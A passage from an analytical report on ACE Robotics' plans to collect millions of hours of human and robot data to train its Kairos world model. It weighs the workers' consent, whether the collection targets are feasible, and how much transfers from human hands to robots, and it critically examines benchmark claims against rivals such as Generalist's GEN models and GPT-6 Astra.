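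There is little public discussion of the workers themselves. zhangxinyue's article mentions that the method needs new ethical frameworks for collecting and using data about human behaviour, but doesn't describe one. A camera on one worker's head would also film colleagues who never agreed to take part. A glove that times every finger movement would produce a detailed record of how fast its wearer works, which an employer might want. Workers may also reasonably ask what they will get for training a machine to do their job. ACE needs thousands of willing people, so consent affects its ability to meet its targets as well as the ethics of doing so.

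The web video in Kairos raises a different privacy question, because most of the people in it are not ACE's partners or employees. *Kairos* says that ACE acquired publicly available material in a compliant way. The labels for videos of people include occupation, gender, age and whether the face is blurred.

### What the hour counts include

According to CnTechPost, Wang said in March 2026 that the industry has about 100,000 hours of data. Wang repeated the figure in August, but it can't cover everything people train robot models on. Kairos alone used human-centred data "on the order of 10⁵ hours", or roughly 30,000 to 300,000 hours. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours in November 2025, with more than 10,000 being added every week.

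At that pace Generalist would have reached about 490,000 hours by April 2026, and that month it reported more than half a million. The company hasn't published a newer total. *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an August article from 华尔街见闻, notes that the training data total for its next model, GEN-1.5, is undisclosed.

Some of the disagreement comes from what counts as an hour of robot data. In its first announcement, Generalist mentioned both collection devices and robots, but in a later one it said that the base models learned from data collected with devices worn by people, and no robot data. *EgoScale* (2026) likewise describes training on more than 20,000 hours of first-person recordings of people. Wang's 100,000 hours makes most sense as an estimate of recordings made with robots, mostly by teleoperation, though he hasn't said so.

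| Count | Date | Hours | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry total, according to Wang | Mar and Aug 2026 | About 100,000 | Unspecified, perhaps only robot recordings |
| Generalist, GEN-0 | Nov 2025 | 270,000 | People wearing or holding devices |
| *EgoScale* | Feb 2026 | Over 20,000 | First-person recordings of people handling objects |
| Generalist, GEN-1 | Apr 2026 | Over 500,000 | People wearing or holding devices |
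| *Kairos*, human stage | Jul 2026 | Roughly 100,000 | First- and third-person recordings of people |
| *Kairos*, first stage | Jul 2026 | Millions | Internet video |
| ACE's target | End of 2027 | 10 million | Unspecified mix |
| ACE's later target | Aug 2028 | Tens of millions | Mostly people wearing sensors |

If Wang's industry figure does cover only robot recordings, his comparison exaggerates the increase ACE is planning. Going from 100,000 hours to ten million is a hundredfold increase, but ACE's ten million would consist largely of recordings of people, so the fair comparison is with Generalist's half a million. That is a twentyfold increase, which is still very large.

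### Whether ACE can collect ten million hours

In March, Wang's target was ten million hours by 2027. In August, it was "tens of millions" within two years, or by August 2028. The two targets are compatible, but they imply a steep acceleration. Starting from Kairos's 100,000 hours in August 2026, ACE would have to add about 140,000 hours a week to reach ten million by the end of 2027. It would then need to add about 300,000 a week to reach even twenty million by August 2028. Generalist, which had a long head start, was adding a little over 10,000 a week when it last gave a rate.

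Collecting ten million hours of data would take about 3,300 workers, each recording six hours a day for 500 working days. There were about 340 working days between the August interview and the end of 2027, so finishing by then would take about 4,900 workers, fewer than a large electronics factory employs. Collecting the data by teleoperation would also require 4,900 robots, which would be physically possible in a country that delivered 40,000 humanoids in half a year, but far more expensive.

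Six usable hours per shift is optimistic, though. 华尔街见闻 quotes an estimate by Ding Yan (丁琰), co-chief technology officer of another Chinese robot company, that matching Generalist's 270,000 hours would take about a thousand people most or all of a year. That is 270 hours per person, or between 1.1 and 1.6 hours per working day. At that rate ACE would need roughly 18,000 to 27,000 people to meet the 2027 deadline. Ding was describing a team starting from nothing, whereas ACE's workers can wear the sensors through an ordinary shift, so ACE would probably need fewer people than that, but more than it would at six usable hours per shift.

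ACE may also have enough money to collect ten million hours of data. It raised more than $100 million in the first half of 2026, and if each hour costs $5 in equipment, payments and processing, the total would be $50 million. At $20 an hour, the total would be $200 million, and ACE would need new investors before it finished.

Computer processing is a smaller problem. *Kairos* reports that in one day, an eight-GPU machine can cut 8,640 hours of video into clips, filter about 18,300 hours, or caption about 4,700 hours. At those rates, all three steps would take about 3,850 machine-days for ten million hours of video, so a hundred machines could finish in less than six weeks. Reconstructing hand movements would add to that time.

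ACE could also generate some of the ten million hours. CnTechPost's account of the March target describes ACE as "combining world models and simulation technology" with the larger volume of data, but doesn't specify whether synthetic hours count towards the total. The distilled version of Kairos produces 5 seconds of video in 3 seconds on four A800 chips. At that rate, a thousand groups of four chips could generate ten million hours in about 250 days. But these videos would contain only what Kairos has already learned, plus its mistakes, and ACE's developers warn against treating generated data as automatically valid experience.

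Timing is a bigger problem for the forecast than volume. Wang expected both the ten million hours of data and the ChatGPT moment by the end of 2027, but a model needs time to train on the data before its release. Generalist said in November 2025 that its system could process 6.85 years of recordings, or about 60,000 hours, per day of training. At that speed, one pass through ten million hours would take five and a half months. According to 华尔街见闻, GEN-1.5 spent more than eight months in pretraining. ACE could buy more chips or add new recordings during training, but a model released by the end of 2027 will probably have learned from only part of the data that Wang says the breakthrough needs.

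### From web video to robot data

ACE trains Kairos in three stages, ordered by how directly the recordings show somebody acting on the world.

The first stage uses millions of hours of internet video. The model trains first on low-resolution still images, then on short clips, and finally on high-resolution clips of up to 15 seconds. The footage shows objects falling, colliding, bending and disappearing behind each other. From it the model learns how scenes generally change, but it can also learn to make wrong predictions. A model trained on many clips of people walking up to automatic doors might predict that any door will open when a robot approaches.

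The second stage trains only the video network, using the 100,000 or so hours of human activity mixed with video of robots. When a person opens a cupboard, what they do next usually shows why they opened it. The captions at first describe a clip in detail and later read more like instructions, so the model learns to connect "put the bottles away" with the long series of events that follows.

Robot recordings, which pair camera footage with a record of what the motors did, come last. They include the public datasets AgiBotWorld-Beta and DROID. The network that produces movements starts learning at this point, together with the video network, under the joint objective described earlier. Robot data is the scarcest kind, and this order lets ACE reserve it for what can only be learned from robots, instead of using teleoperated hours to teach the model that dropped things fall.

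### Why a fumble may be worth more than a success

Wang's targets are all about volume, but ACE's developers spend much of *Kairos* arguing that volume is a poor measure of data. They propose "control information density" instead:

CID(d) = [H(Θ | D) − H(Θ | D ∪ {d})] / Cost(d)

Here D is the data the model already has, d is a new recording, and Θ stands for the unknown facts that matter for control, such as how firmly a robot must hold a wet bottle. H is the remaining uncertainty about those facts. The formula divides the uncertainty a recording removes by the recording's cost.

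If the model gives a 20-newton grip a 99% chance of holding a bottle and a 5-newton grip a 50% chance, the first outcome carries 0.08 bits of uncertainty and the second carries one bit. A recording of the 5-newton grip is therefore worth about 12 times as much as one of the 20-newton grip, if the two cost the same, whether or not the bottle slips. ACE's ranking follows this logic. It puts failures just beyond the limit of what works first, along with recoveries from them, followed by successes that only just worked, recordings with a lot of contact, routine successes and ordinary video. Spectacular failures that teach nothing about the limit don't rank highly.

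This is a good argument, and it counts against some of the data that ACE is now collecting. A production line is designed to prevent failures. If one cycle of an assembly job takes 30 seconds, a worker repeats it 720 times in six hours, and most repetitions after the first few dozen will teach a model very little. Generalist's experiments support this. The company compared eight pretraining datasets and concluded that quality and diversity mattered more than volume. It records data in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces.

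Leaving people's fumbles in the recordings may help. GEN-1.5 sometimes recovers from a failed attempt by trying another approach. Generalist isn't certain why, but Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, suspects that the errors and corrections in the human recordings are an important reason, 华尔街见闻 reports. A team that trims every recording down to a clean success would lose them. But some failures are specific to a body. A metal gripper loses hold of a bottle at a different force than a person does, and only recordings of the gripper can show what that force is.

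ACE can't yet select data by control information density. *Kairos* acknowledges that the current software doesn't calculate it, and lists detectors for slips, near-collisions and second attempts as future work. The existing filters use criteria such as sharpness, attractiveness, amount of motion and duplication. Some of these could remove informative clips. A bottle that suddenly falls is likely to be blurry, and the software removes clips that are too blurry or have too much motion. Twelve days after the report's date, ACE announced an "Information-Density Law" along with its five levels of data. The levels sort recordings by type, which is a useful start, but a law would need a measured relationship between density and performance.

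### Whether recordings of people help robots

ACE's best evidence is an experiment in which the developers trained Kairos with and without the human-centred data and kept the other settings the same. Adding the data raised success on LIBERO-Plus's simulated tasks from 83.0% to 89.0%, cutting failures by about a third. But the version without it also saw less data overall, so the gain could have come from the larger quantity. To show that video of people at work is especially useful, ACE would have to replace the 100,000 hours of it with the same amount of other video and find that the model does worse.

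In a second comparison, when ACE added the human data, Kairos's score for following instructions in generated videos rose from 2.10 to 2.33, but its total score rose by only 0.17, from 9.08 to 9.25. If the total is a plain sum, as it is in the report's other results on WorldModelBench, the remaining scores fell by a combined 0.06. The model may therefore have learned more from the recordings about what people are trying to do than about physics. Wang's case for environmental capture is largely about physics, but these videos do not test ACE's force-sensing gloves.

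Generalist offers stronger evidence on real robots. Without pretraining, its models averaged a 19% success rate at servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0, pretrained on 270,000 hours of human recordings, averaged 64%, and GEN-1 averaged 99%. Each GEN-1 result needed about an hour of robot data, from which the model had to learn both the task and the robot's body. The rise from 19% to 64% shows the value of human data most clearly, because GEN-1 also had better training methods and more computing power. The results are the company's own and cover three tasks.

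In a much smaller experiment, researchers at the University of Maryland trained a system called HumanEgo on 30 minutes of human demonstrations per task, and it succeeded 92.5% of the time across four real tasks. UMIACS, the university's computing institute, reports that it outperformed teleoperation data collected over the same amount of time by 41%. That would put teleoperation at about 66% if the gap is relative and at 51.5% if it is in percentage points. Part of the reason is probably that people can do more repetitions in half an hour with their own hands than by steering a robot.

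### The mismatch between hands and grippers

The main objection to training robots on human data is that a robot doesn't have human hands. A person can hold a bottle against the palm with three fingers and unscrew the cap with the thumb and forefinger, but a gripper with two jaws can't make an equivalent movement. ACE's developers concede that human behaviour doesn't directly specify what a robot's motors should do, and that human data can't replace robot data.

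Forces don't transfer directly either, even when positions do. To hold an object of mass m between two opposing surfaces, each has to press with a force of at least

N = m·g / (2μ)

where g is gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction. For a half-kilogram bottle, skin with a friction coefficient of 1.0 needs 2.5 newtons, while hard plastic with a coefficient of 0.4 needs 6.1. (The coefficients are illustrative.) A robot that perfectly reproduced the force from ACE's glove would drop the bottle. The glove's readings are still useful, because they show when contact begins, when the grip tightens and how the object responds, but something has to convert them for each new hand.

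*EgoScale* describes one way to do the conversion. Its researchers trained a VLA on the 20,000 hours of human recordings, then on a small amount of data in which human and robot movements were aligned, before teaching it particular tasks. The resulting policy could learn some tasks from a single robot demonstration, and it transferred to robots with quite different hands. The researchers also expect the gap to shrink as robot hands become more like human ones. Generalist's pincers also reduce the gap, by making the human hand more like a gripper.

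Wang again answers that knowledge about the world carries over from one body to another. This is plausible, and the gain on LIBERO-Plus is consistent with it, but the gain is also consistent with the simpler explanation that human data helps by teaching what tasks look like. EgoScale and Generalist got good transfer without building a separate world model, so the success of human recordings supports Wang's choice of data more than his choice of architecture.

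### How much data would be enough

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the shortage as a 100,000-year data gap. That is roughly how long a person would need to read everything that a large language model trains on. At 300 tokens a minute without a break, 15 trillion tokens take about 95,000 years. ACE's target of ten million hours is 1,140 years, which would close only about 1% of the gap. Goldberg doubts that recording alone can close it soon. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful first and letting them gather data as they work.

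The comparison is much closer for GPT-3, the model that came before ChatGPT. Reading its 300 billion training tokens would take about 1,900 years, or nearly 17 million hours. By Goldberg's measure, then, Wang's "tens of millions of hours" is about as much data as GPT-3 had, though Wang hasn't said that he chose the number this way.

Comparing training data by time can mislead in either direction. A minute of video with finger positions and forces contains far more raw data than a minute of reading. But people mostly write down things worth telling somebody, so text is less repetitive than recordings of a task performed 720 times a day. Robot models also don't have to learn everything from robot data. Kairos learns language and much of how scenes change from web data, which leaves less to learn from its robot-specific data. Generalist, however, trains about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch,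 华尔街见闻 reports, on the grounds that it now has enough physical data to do so. In November 2025 the company said that robotics was "no longer limited by data", but Wang and other Chinese robotics executives were still calling data the bottleneck nine months later.

A better way to judge how much is enough is to measure how performance changes as data grows. Generalist finds that the error in predicting the next movement follows a power law,

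L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of pretraining data and D_c and α are constants that depend on the task. Suppose α is 0.1. Twenty times as much data, the step from Generalist's half a million hours to ACE's ten million, would reduce the error by 26%. If α is 0.2, it would reduce it by 45%. These are real gains, but steady ones, and the curve has no point at which a robot suddenly becomes general.

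*EgoScale* reports a similar pattern with a slightly different formula, in which each doubling of human data lowers the error by the same amount. It also found that this error strongly predicts how well a real robot performs, and a company can measure the error without running thousands of robot trials. The gains showed no sign of levelling off within the range tested. But ten million hours is 500 times the largest amount tested, and the formula can't hold forever, since it would eventually give an error below zero.

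Smooth progress can still feel sudden, because gains on each step compound over a long chore. If a robot's success rate per step rises from 90% to 98%, its success rate on a ten-step chore rises from 35% to 82%. Generalist may have seen a jump of this kind. Its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the model succeeded 59% of the time on ten new tasks after a single demonstration, with no change to its parameters, and 83% of the time after five minutes of data per task. Nobody trained it specifically to learn from one example. Fan cautions that the result depends on how close the new tasks are to what the model had already seen, and the company hasn't released enough detail for outsiders to check this. Still, the result gives some support to Wang's November claim about learning from a few examples, at least for a model already trained on an enormous amount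 of data.

The model must also be big enough to learn from more data. In Generalist's experiments, models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The open version of Kairos has 4 billion parameters and the newer one has 8 billion. Kairos has a different design from Generalist's models, so the size it needs may differ, but if it is similar, the smaller version could be too small to benefit from much of the data ACE plans to collect. A larger model would take longer to compute each movement on the robot's own computer, unless ACE trained a large model on the full dataset and then distilled it into a smaller one for the robot.

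## What tests show robot models can do

ACE's main public evidence for its approach is a set of benchmark results. In June 2026, ACE Robotics (2026) announced that Kairos ranked first among world models and VLAs on four benchmarks, based on the public leaderboards as of 12 June. None of the four uses a real robot. WorldModelBench-Robot and DreamGen Bench score videos that a model generates, while RoboTwin 2.0 and LIBERO-Plus count how often a simulated robot completes its task.

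Video scores measure whether a model's predictions look plausible. A model that predicts bottles will pass through shelves will mislead a robot, so a low score is a bad sign, but a high score doesn't show that a robot can use the predictions. Simulations test whether the model can produce movements that work. Researchers can run thousands of attempts under controlled conditions, although the simulated objects are only as realistic as their programming. Tests on real robots in unfamiliar places are the closest to what people mean by a ChatGPT moment, but they are slow and expensive, so they tend to cover few tasks and few attempts.

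Kairos's leads are narrow, and it ranks second or lower on some tests not included in the June announcement. The table compares it with the best rival on each test, using results from *Kairos*.

| Test | Kairos | Best rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldModelBench, robot scenes | 9.30 | Cosmos3-Nano, 9.26 | +0.04 |
| DreamGen Bench | 0.618 | Wan 2.2 (14 billion), 0.611 | +0.007 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, average | 96.1% | MotuBrain, 96.0% | +0.1 |
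| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 95.2% | MotuBrain, 96.1% | −0.9 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 89.0% | ACoT-VLA, 88.0% | +1.0 |
| PAI-Bench, robot scenes | 82.57 | ABot-PhysWorld with preference training, 84.91 | −2.34 |
| WorldModelBench, all scenes, from an image | 8.89 | Cosmos 2.5 (14 billion), 8.95 | −0.06 |

These results are still impressive for a model with 4 billion parameters, since Cosmos3-Nano has 16 billion and ABot-PhysWorld has 14 billion. Outside researchers also designed all four benchmarks in the announcement. But matching much larger models does not make it the best, and only some of these gaps are large enough to be meaningful.

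### Scores for generated video

In WorldModelBench, a model receives an instruction and usually a starting image, then generates a video of what happens next. It can earn up to 3 points for following the instruction, 5 for obeying physical rules and 2 for the quality of the frames and the motion between them. The physical rules cover Newtonian motion, deformation, fluids, gravity and whether solid objects pass through each other.

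On the robot scenes, Kairos and Cosmos3-Nano have identical scores for following instructions, every physical rule and the quality of individual frames. They differ only in the quality of motion over time, where Kairos scores 1.00 and Cosmos3-Nano scores 0.96. All the scores are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that the test has about 50 videos and that Kairos ranks first because of two of them.

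The test is also too easy to separate good models. Every model in the comparison has a perfect score for Newtonian motion and for fluids, and only one falls short on gravity, by 0.02. VideoPhy, a more general test of how solids and liquids interact, is much harder. A video passes only if it shows the right objects and actions and obeys the laws of physics. Kairos leads there too, ahead of the larger version of Cosmos 2.5, but it passes only 45.55% of the time. Neither test measures how well Kairos would predict a slipping bottle.

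DreamGen Bench, which was built for robotics, has a model generate videos of a humanoid handling new objects, performing new behaviours and working in new environments. It scores each video on whether it follows the instruction and is physically plausible. Kairos has the highest average for physics, at 0.538, and is just behind the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 for following instructions, at 0.698 against 0.703. ACE took Wan's scores from elsewhere instead of running the model itself, so such a small difference could easily come from the set-up.

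According to ACE's announcement, Kairos "led globally" on new behaviours and new environments. The detailed scores support this for behaviours. In new environments, Kairos has the best physics score, but it follows instructions correctly 69.0% of the time, compared with 79.3% for Cosmos3-Nano. With new objects, the figures are 66.0% for Kairos and 84.0% for the smaller version of Cosmos 2.5. These gaps matter because a robot in an unfamiliar home would face both new objects and a new environment.

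On the robot scenes in PAI-Bench, Kairos is the best model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It scores 0.05 below Cosmos3-Nano and also trails ABot-PhysWorld, which its developers improved by training it on preferences between outcomes. Before that training, ABot-PhysWorld nearly matches Kairos on PAI-Bench (82.32 against 82.57) but scores much lower on DreamGen Bench (0.459 against 0.618). This mismatch suggests that the benchmarks don't all measure a single ability to predict the physical world.

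ACE also asked ten volunteers to rank the videos without knowing which model had made them. In robot scenes from WorldModelBench, they preferred Kairos to the larger Cosmos 2.5 in 65.0% of comparisons. On DreamGen Bench, Kairos won only 47.6% of comparisons with the same model, even though its automated score was much higher, at 0.618 against 0.487. Human judges can overlook physical errors, so the automated scores aren't necessarily wrong. But when human rankings and automated scores disagree this much, a lead in the third decimal place doesn't show which model predicts better.

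### Whether better video means better control

The main reason to care about these scores is the research mentioned earlier, in which models that scored higher on DreamGen Bench also produced better training videos for robots. That supports using Kairos to make training data. It is weaker evidence for using Kairos to choose a robot's movements, which requires predicting how the outcome depends on what the robot does. A model could score well by always showing a competent robot finishing the job, but it would be useless for deciding which of two grasps will fail.

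Meta's robot performed better when it planned with V-JEPA 2's summaries than with Cosmos's complete pictures, though Cosmos was also much slower. *Kairos* cites other research in which representations that capture a scene's meaning were more useful for planning than those designed to reconstruct the picture.

In June, Wang Zhongyuan, who heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), said that many existing tests focus on video generation, which doesn't represent the core ability of a world model, according to 北京商报's *物理AI有了新考场* (2026). BAAI published its own rankings in November, but its world-model ranking, which tests 16 models on 1,113 problems, still covers mainly video generators. 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026) reports that the best model, Kling 4.0, scored 53.32, and that open models averaged 30.3 against 48.7 for closed ones. BAAI found weaknesses in spatial reasoning,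 physical laws, cause and effect, and working out forces and poses under constraints. These abilities are most of what a world model is supposed to contribute to a robot. The scores leave far more room for improvement than those on WorldModelBench.

### Task success in simulation

RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, such as handing a block from one arm to the other or hanging up a mug. The robot attempts each task in clean scenes and in randomised ones, where the software varies the background, lighting, clutter, table height and the wording of the instruction. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Hong Kong proposed it with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

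The official protocol specifies 100 attempts per task in each of two conditions, or 10,000 attempts across the 50 tasks. Kairos's lead of 0.1 percentage points over MotuBrain would therefore amount to ten extra successes. If the attempts are independent, the standard error on a 96% success rate is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 10,000), or about 0.2 points, which is twice the lead. Training the same model again can also change its score by more than 0.1 points. *DiffWAM* (2026) reports RoboTwin averages of 92.43%, 92.49% and 92.65% from three training runs of another world-action model.

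The separate scores for each condition are more informative. Kairos beats MotuBrain by 1.1 points in clean scenes but loses by 0.9 in randomised ones. If both teams used 100 attempts per task, each difference is larger than chance would usually produce. The randomised scenes, where MotuBrain leads, are closer to working somewhere unfamiliar.

Training data matters far more than any of these differences. DiffWAM averages 92.5% across the clean and randomised tests when trained on all the available data, but only 37.4% when trained on clean scenes alone. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, the official leaderboard requires the harder version, in which teams train on 50 clean demonstrations of each task and then report their success rates in both conditions.

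By 23 October the leader on that board was PrismWAM, a world-action model from a team led by Li Yiming of Tsinghua University. 机器之心's *RoboTwin第一、RoboDojo领跑* (2026), an article that the developers supplied, gives the model's average score as 83.67%, with 75.5% in randomised scenes. Kairos's published score of 96.1% is much higher, but under the official rules it would have put Kairos first. The most likely explanation is that ACE trained Kairos on randomised scenes as well, as DiffWAM's developers did for their higher score. If so, ACE's result can be genuine but doesn't show how well a robot copes with variety it hasn't practised on, which is what the leaderboard now tests.

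The average of 75.5% also hides big differences between tasks. *PrismWAM* (2026) reports results by task for two versions of the model. In randomised scenes, the stronger version puts out a burger and fries successfully every time and picks up two bottles 96% of the time. It moves a can next to a pot 47% of the time, compared with 100% in clean scenes, and opens a microwave 3% of the time. Its average is close to Wang Xingxing's 80%, but an owner would still find that it almost always failed at some chores.

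### LIBERO-Plus and unfamiliar conditions

ACE calls its LIBERO-Plus result one of its most significant. The benchmark, proposed by the Shanghai Innovation Institute and three universities, takes tasks from an older benchmark and changes one of seven things: the camera angle, robot, instruction wording, lighting, background, image noise or object layout. Kairos has the highest average but leads in only two of the seven categories.

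| What changes | Kairos | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | 95.5% | ACoT-VLA and RoVLA, 96.6% |
| Robot | 72.6% | π0.5, 79.4% |
| Wording | 86.8% | ProGAL-VLA, 93.6% |
| Lighting | 97.7% | ABot-M0, 96.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | ACoT-VLA, 97.1% |
| Image noise | 96.8% | ACoT-VLA, 95.9% |
| Layout | 81.5% | π0.5, 87.0% |

The average still matters, because a useful robot has to cope with all seven kinds of change, and each rival has a serious weakness. RoVLA, for example, succeeds only 32.0% of the time when the robot changes. But the two categories that Kairos wins involve changes in how the picture looks. Kairos is weakest when the robot or the layout changes, where a model that understands objects and movement should have its biggest advantage over a VLA. π0.5, an ordinary VLA, is well ahead of it in both. At least for this version of Kairos, this counts against Wang Xiaogang's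 idea that the intelligence is in the world model and carries over from one body to another.

ACE's announcement presents the LIBERO-Plus result as a sign that robots could adapt to homes, factories and shops with much less retraining. But ACE made separate versions of *Kairos* for LIBERO-Plus and RoboTwin, according to the model card, so no single version holds all four first places. The benchmarks don't show how well Kairos would work in an unfamiliar shop without a version made for it.

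RoboDojo, a newer and largely simulated benchmark, tests a wider range of abilities, including memory, precision, long tasks and open-ended tasks. Scores are much lower, and the leaders have changed quickly. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly led in September, ahead of specialised systems such as π0.5, although it had to stop for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. By late October, the highest score listed by 机器之心 was 57.1, for a system called RoboDoctor.

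RoboDoctor combines PrismWAM with an agent that reasons about the task. In one mode, PrismWAM controls the robot while the agent reviews each proposed movement, steps in if it expects a mistake, and checks the result. In another mode, the agent plans the movements itself. RoboDoctor uses a few warm-up attempts to decide which mode suits a task. The agent stores corrections that work and the conditions in which they apply, so the system improves without changing either model's weights.

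This is some of the better evidence for Wang Xiaogang's view in November that a general-purpose model can help a robot explore and learn from a few attempts. It also supports Liu Chunxiao's emphasis on repairing errors. But RoboDojo gives credit for partly finished tasks, so a score of 57.1 doesn't necessarily mean that the robot finished 57% of them, and even the leader is far from doing most of what it is asked to do.

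### What the developers of Kairos have yet to test

ACE's researchers describe their results more cautiously than the company does in its announcements. In *Kairos*, they call the benchmark scores "proxy evidence" and list what they would have to measure on real robots before claiming that the model reduces costly mistakes.

The most important question is whether the outcomes Kairos predicts match real ones. To test this, researchers would have Kairos predict the result of a movement, have a robot make that movement from the same starting position, and compare the predicted and actual results. They would need to repeat this with different movements from the same start, because a model might correctly predict that bottles usually end up on the shelf without being able to tell a good approach from a bad one.

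How much a robot gains from predicting the results of its movements depends on how often its world model identifies the better one. Suppose a robot can approach a shelf from the front or the side. One approach works 90% of the time and the other 60%, but the better approach varies from shelf to shelf. A robot that picks at random succeeds 75% of the time. If its world model identifies the better approach in 80% of cases, it succeeds 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of the time. If the model is right only half the time, predicting both outcomes adds several seconds without improving the success rate. Nobody has published how often Kairos identifies the better movement, although Kairos 3.1 is supposed to rank possible movements this way.

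The researchers also want to know whether Kairos can predict failures, and whether blocking risky movements would make a robot safer without stopping it from working. If 100 of every 1,000 grasps would fail, a model that flags 160 grasps, including 80 of those that would fail, prevents 80 failures but also interrupts 80 grasps that would have succeeded. That might be acceptable in a shop at night, but it would be irritating in a robot clearing a dinner table.

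The list also includes recovery and calibration. To test recovery, testers would deliberately make a robot fail, then measure how often it recovers and how often a person has to help. If a model is well calibrated, movements it gives a 90% chance of success should succeed about 90% of the time. An overconfident model would be dangerous even if it usually ranked the options correctly.

Finally, the researchers haven't shown that experience generated by Kairos improves a real robot's policy. They would need to train or select one policy with generated attempts and another without them, then compare the two on the same real tasks. This test is the most relevant to the forecast because, if world models are to bring about the breakthrough, robots that use them should do measurably better than robots that don't on tasks neither was trained for. The iWAM experiments described earlier found such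 an advantage for a different model, on three tasks.

### Results on real robots

On 24 November 2026, BAAI published the largest shared test on real robots covered here. Ten models made 5,000 attempts at 50 tasks, or about ten attempts per model on each task. InternVLA-A1.5 came first with 66.56 points. If those points are close to a success rate, the margin of error on its about 500 attempts is roughly 4 percentage points either way. Results for a single task are much less certain, since a robot that succeeds in seven of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

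BAAI also recorded 4,600 training episodes for these tasks, about 92 for each, so the models had presumably been trained on the tasks they were tested on. The best model was still more than 13 points below Wang Xingxing's 80%, which is meant to apply in unfamiliar places. BAAI found that models that completed the same task differed in how smoothly and efficiently they did it.

In BAAI's separate simulation ranking, which covered ten models, 98 tasks and 42,000 attempts, π0.5 came first with a score of 59.83. In the RoboTwin comparison in *Kairos*, however, π0.5 averages 79.8% and trails nearly every other model. BAAI may not have tested the models that beat it there. Even so, simulated rankings are a poor guide to which robot brain a customer should buy, because the same VLA can be near the bottom of one and at the top of another, and a different model won on real robots.

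The real-robot results described earlier, set beside BAAI's, give a rough idea of how success depends on preparation and on who chooses the tasks.

| Model | Test | Preparation for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Moving a cup or a box in two new laboratories | None there, but photographs of each stage | 80% and 65% |
| iWAM, faster version | Three pick-and-place tasks in a new place | None there | 85% |
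| GEN-1.5 | Ten new tasks | One demonstration each | 59% |
| GEN-1.5 | The same ten tasks | Five minutes of data each | 83% |
| GEN-1 | Vacuum servicing, box folding, phone packing | About an hour of robot data each | 99% |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | BAAI's 50 tasks | About 92 recordings per task | 66.56 points |

Robots can now do short, simple tasks in new places most of the time, and a company can get close to perfect reliability on a task it has chosen and prepared for. The models in BAAI's test scored much lower than the 99%, although they also had practice. The tests used different models and may have scored them differently, so the gap doesn't show how much companies overstate their results. But an outside organisation choosing 50 tasks will include some that no developer would have picked for a demonstration, and so would a household.

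None of these results covers long chores in many unfamiliar homes. The tests in new places involve moving one or a few objects, and an 80% to 85% success rate at that is far from enough. If a robot completed each step 85% of the time and couldn't retry, it would finish only about 20% of ten-step chores. GEN-1.5's improvement with five minutes of data is more encouraging for commercial use, because a shop or hotel could provide that much data. It is less helpful for a robot that has to start work as soon as it arrives in someone's kitchen.

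The people running BAAI's tests are also cautious. The head of its world-model centre told 北京商报 that physical AI is at the start of a 100-kilometre marathon, and that many models can complete tasks in a prepared laboratory but are still far from ready for real industrial settings. Wang Zhongyuan still told 智东西 that world models are the future. He thinks VLAs are good at particular tasks but weaker at complex reasoning and generalisation, and he expects both kinds of model to survive. BAAI has a stake in world models because it announced its own world-action model, Innata-0, on the same day. It says Innata-0 leads the open models on WorldArena 2.0, a test of predicting the world, with a score of 67.63.

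### ACE-Brain-0.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In October ACE announced that ACE-Brain-0.6, a 9-billion-parameter model separate from Kairos, had outperformed GPT-6 Astra. TechNode's *SenseTime co-founder’s ACE Robotics releases model for robot spatial perception* (2026) reports that it beat Astra on six of eight benchmarks. These benchmarks test visual grounding, the ability to connect words to the right place in an image, but not whether a robot can do a task.

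A typical question shows the model a picture of a kitchen and asks where to hold the mug. The model answers with coordinates, which are correct if they fall on the handle. Other questions ask it to point to every bottle, count books, find free space beside a toilet or decide whether one object would fit next to another. The model can also answer that the object isn't there.

Grounding matters because a robot can reason correctly about a task and still reach for the wrong spot. *ACE-Brain-0.6* (2026) describes how Astra folded a T-shirt into a square. Astra wrote a program that picked out the shirt by its colour and used the outline to estimate that the shirt was about 363 millimetres long and 300 wide. The fold had to be 63 millimetres deep to remove the difference, so Astra had two robot arms move the hem about twice that distance, 125 millimetres. If it had misplaced the outline, the shirt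 would have been folded badly even with correct arithmetic. Astra made this kind of mistake in another example, where it put the point for lifting a mug just outside the handle.

ACE built its model by training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on questions whose answers a program can check. ACE made the questions from recordings of robots and people and from labelled pictures. The table shows the model's results on seven public tests and on ACE's own test, RobotGrounding.

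| Test | What it covers | ACE-Brain-0.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where2Place | Free space | 81.44 | 71.10 |
| PixMo-Count | Counting | 86.96 | 88.10 |
| RoboSpatial | Spatial relations and free space | 76.56 | 69.55 |
| RefSpatial | Descriptions with spatial constraints | 71.84 | 80.14 |
| PointArena | Pointing, including to every match | 74.13 | 75.36 |
| RoboAfford | Parts of objects and where to act | 88.14 | 84.94 |
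| ShareRobot | Where to take hold | 48.82 | 46.60 |
| Average of these seven | | 75.41 | 73.68 |
| RobotGrounding | Robot scenes, 14 types of question | 93.42 | 91.10 |

These figures come from the updated model, which wins five of the eight tests. The first release, on 19 October, won six. According to 钛媒体's *大晓机器人推出具身空间智能API，七项评测均分超GPT-6 Astra*, ACE then increased the training data from about 1.1 million examples to 1.5 million, which raised the public average to 75.41. The first version averaged 74.53. But the update also lowered some scores. 母 (2026) reports in *9B具身模型六项评测超过GPT-6 Astra，大晓机器人发布新基模* that the first version had scored 89.41 on PixMo-Count, ahead of Astra. He adds that the results still need more third-party checks.

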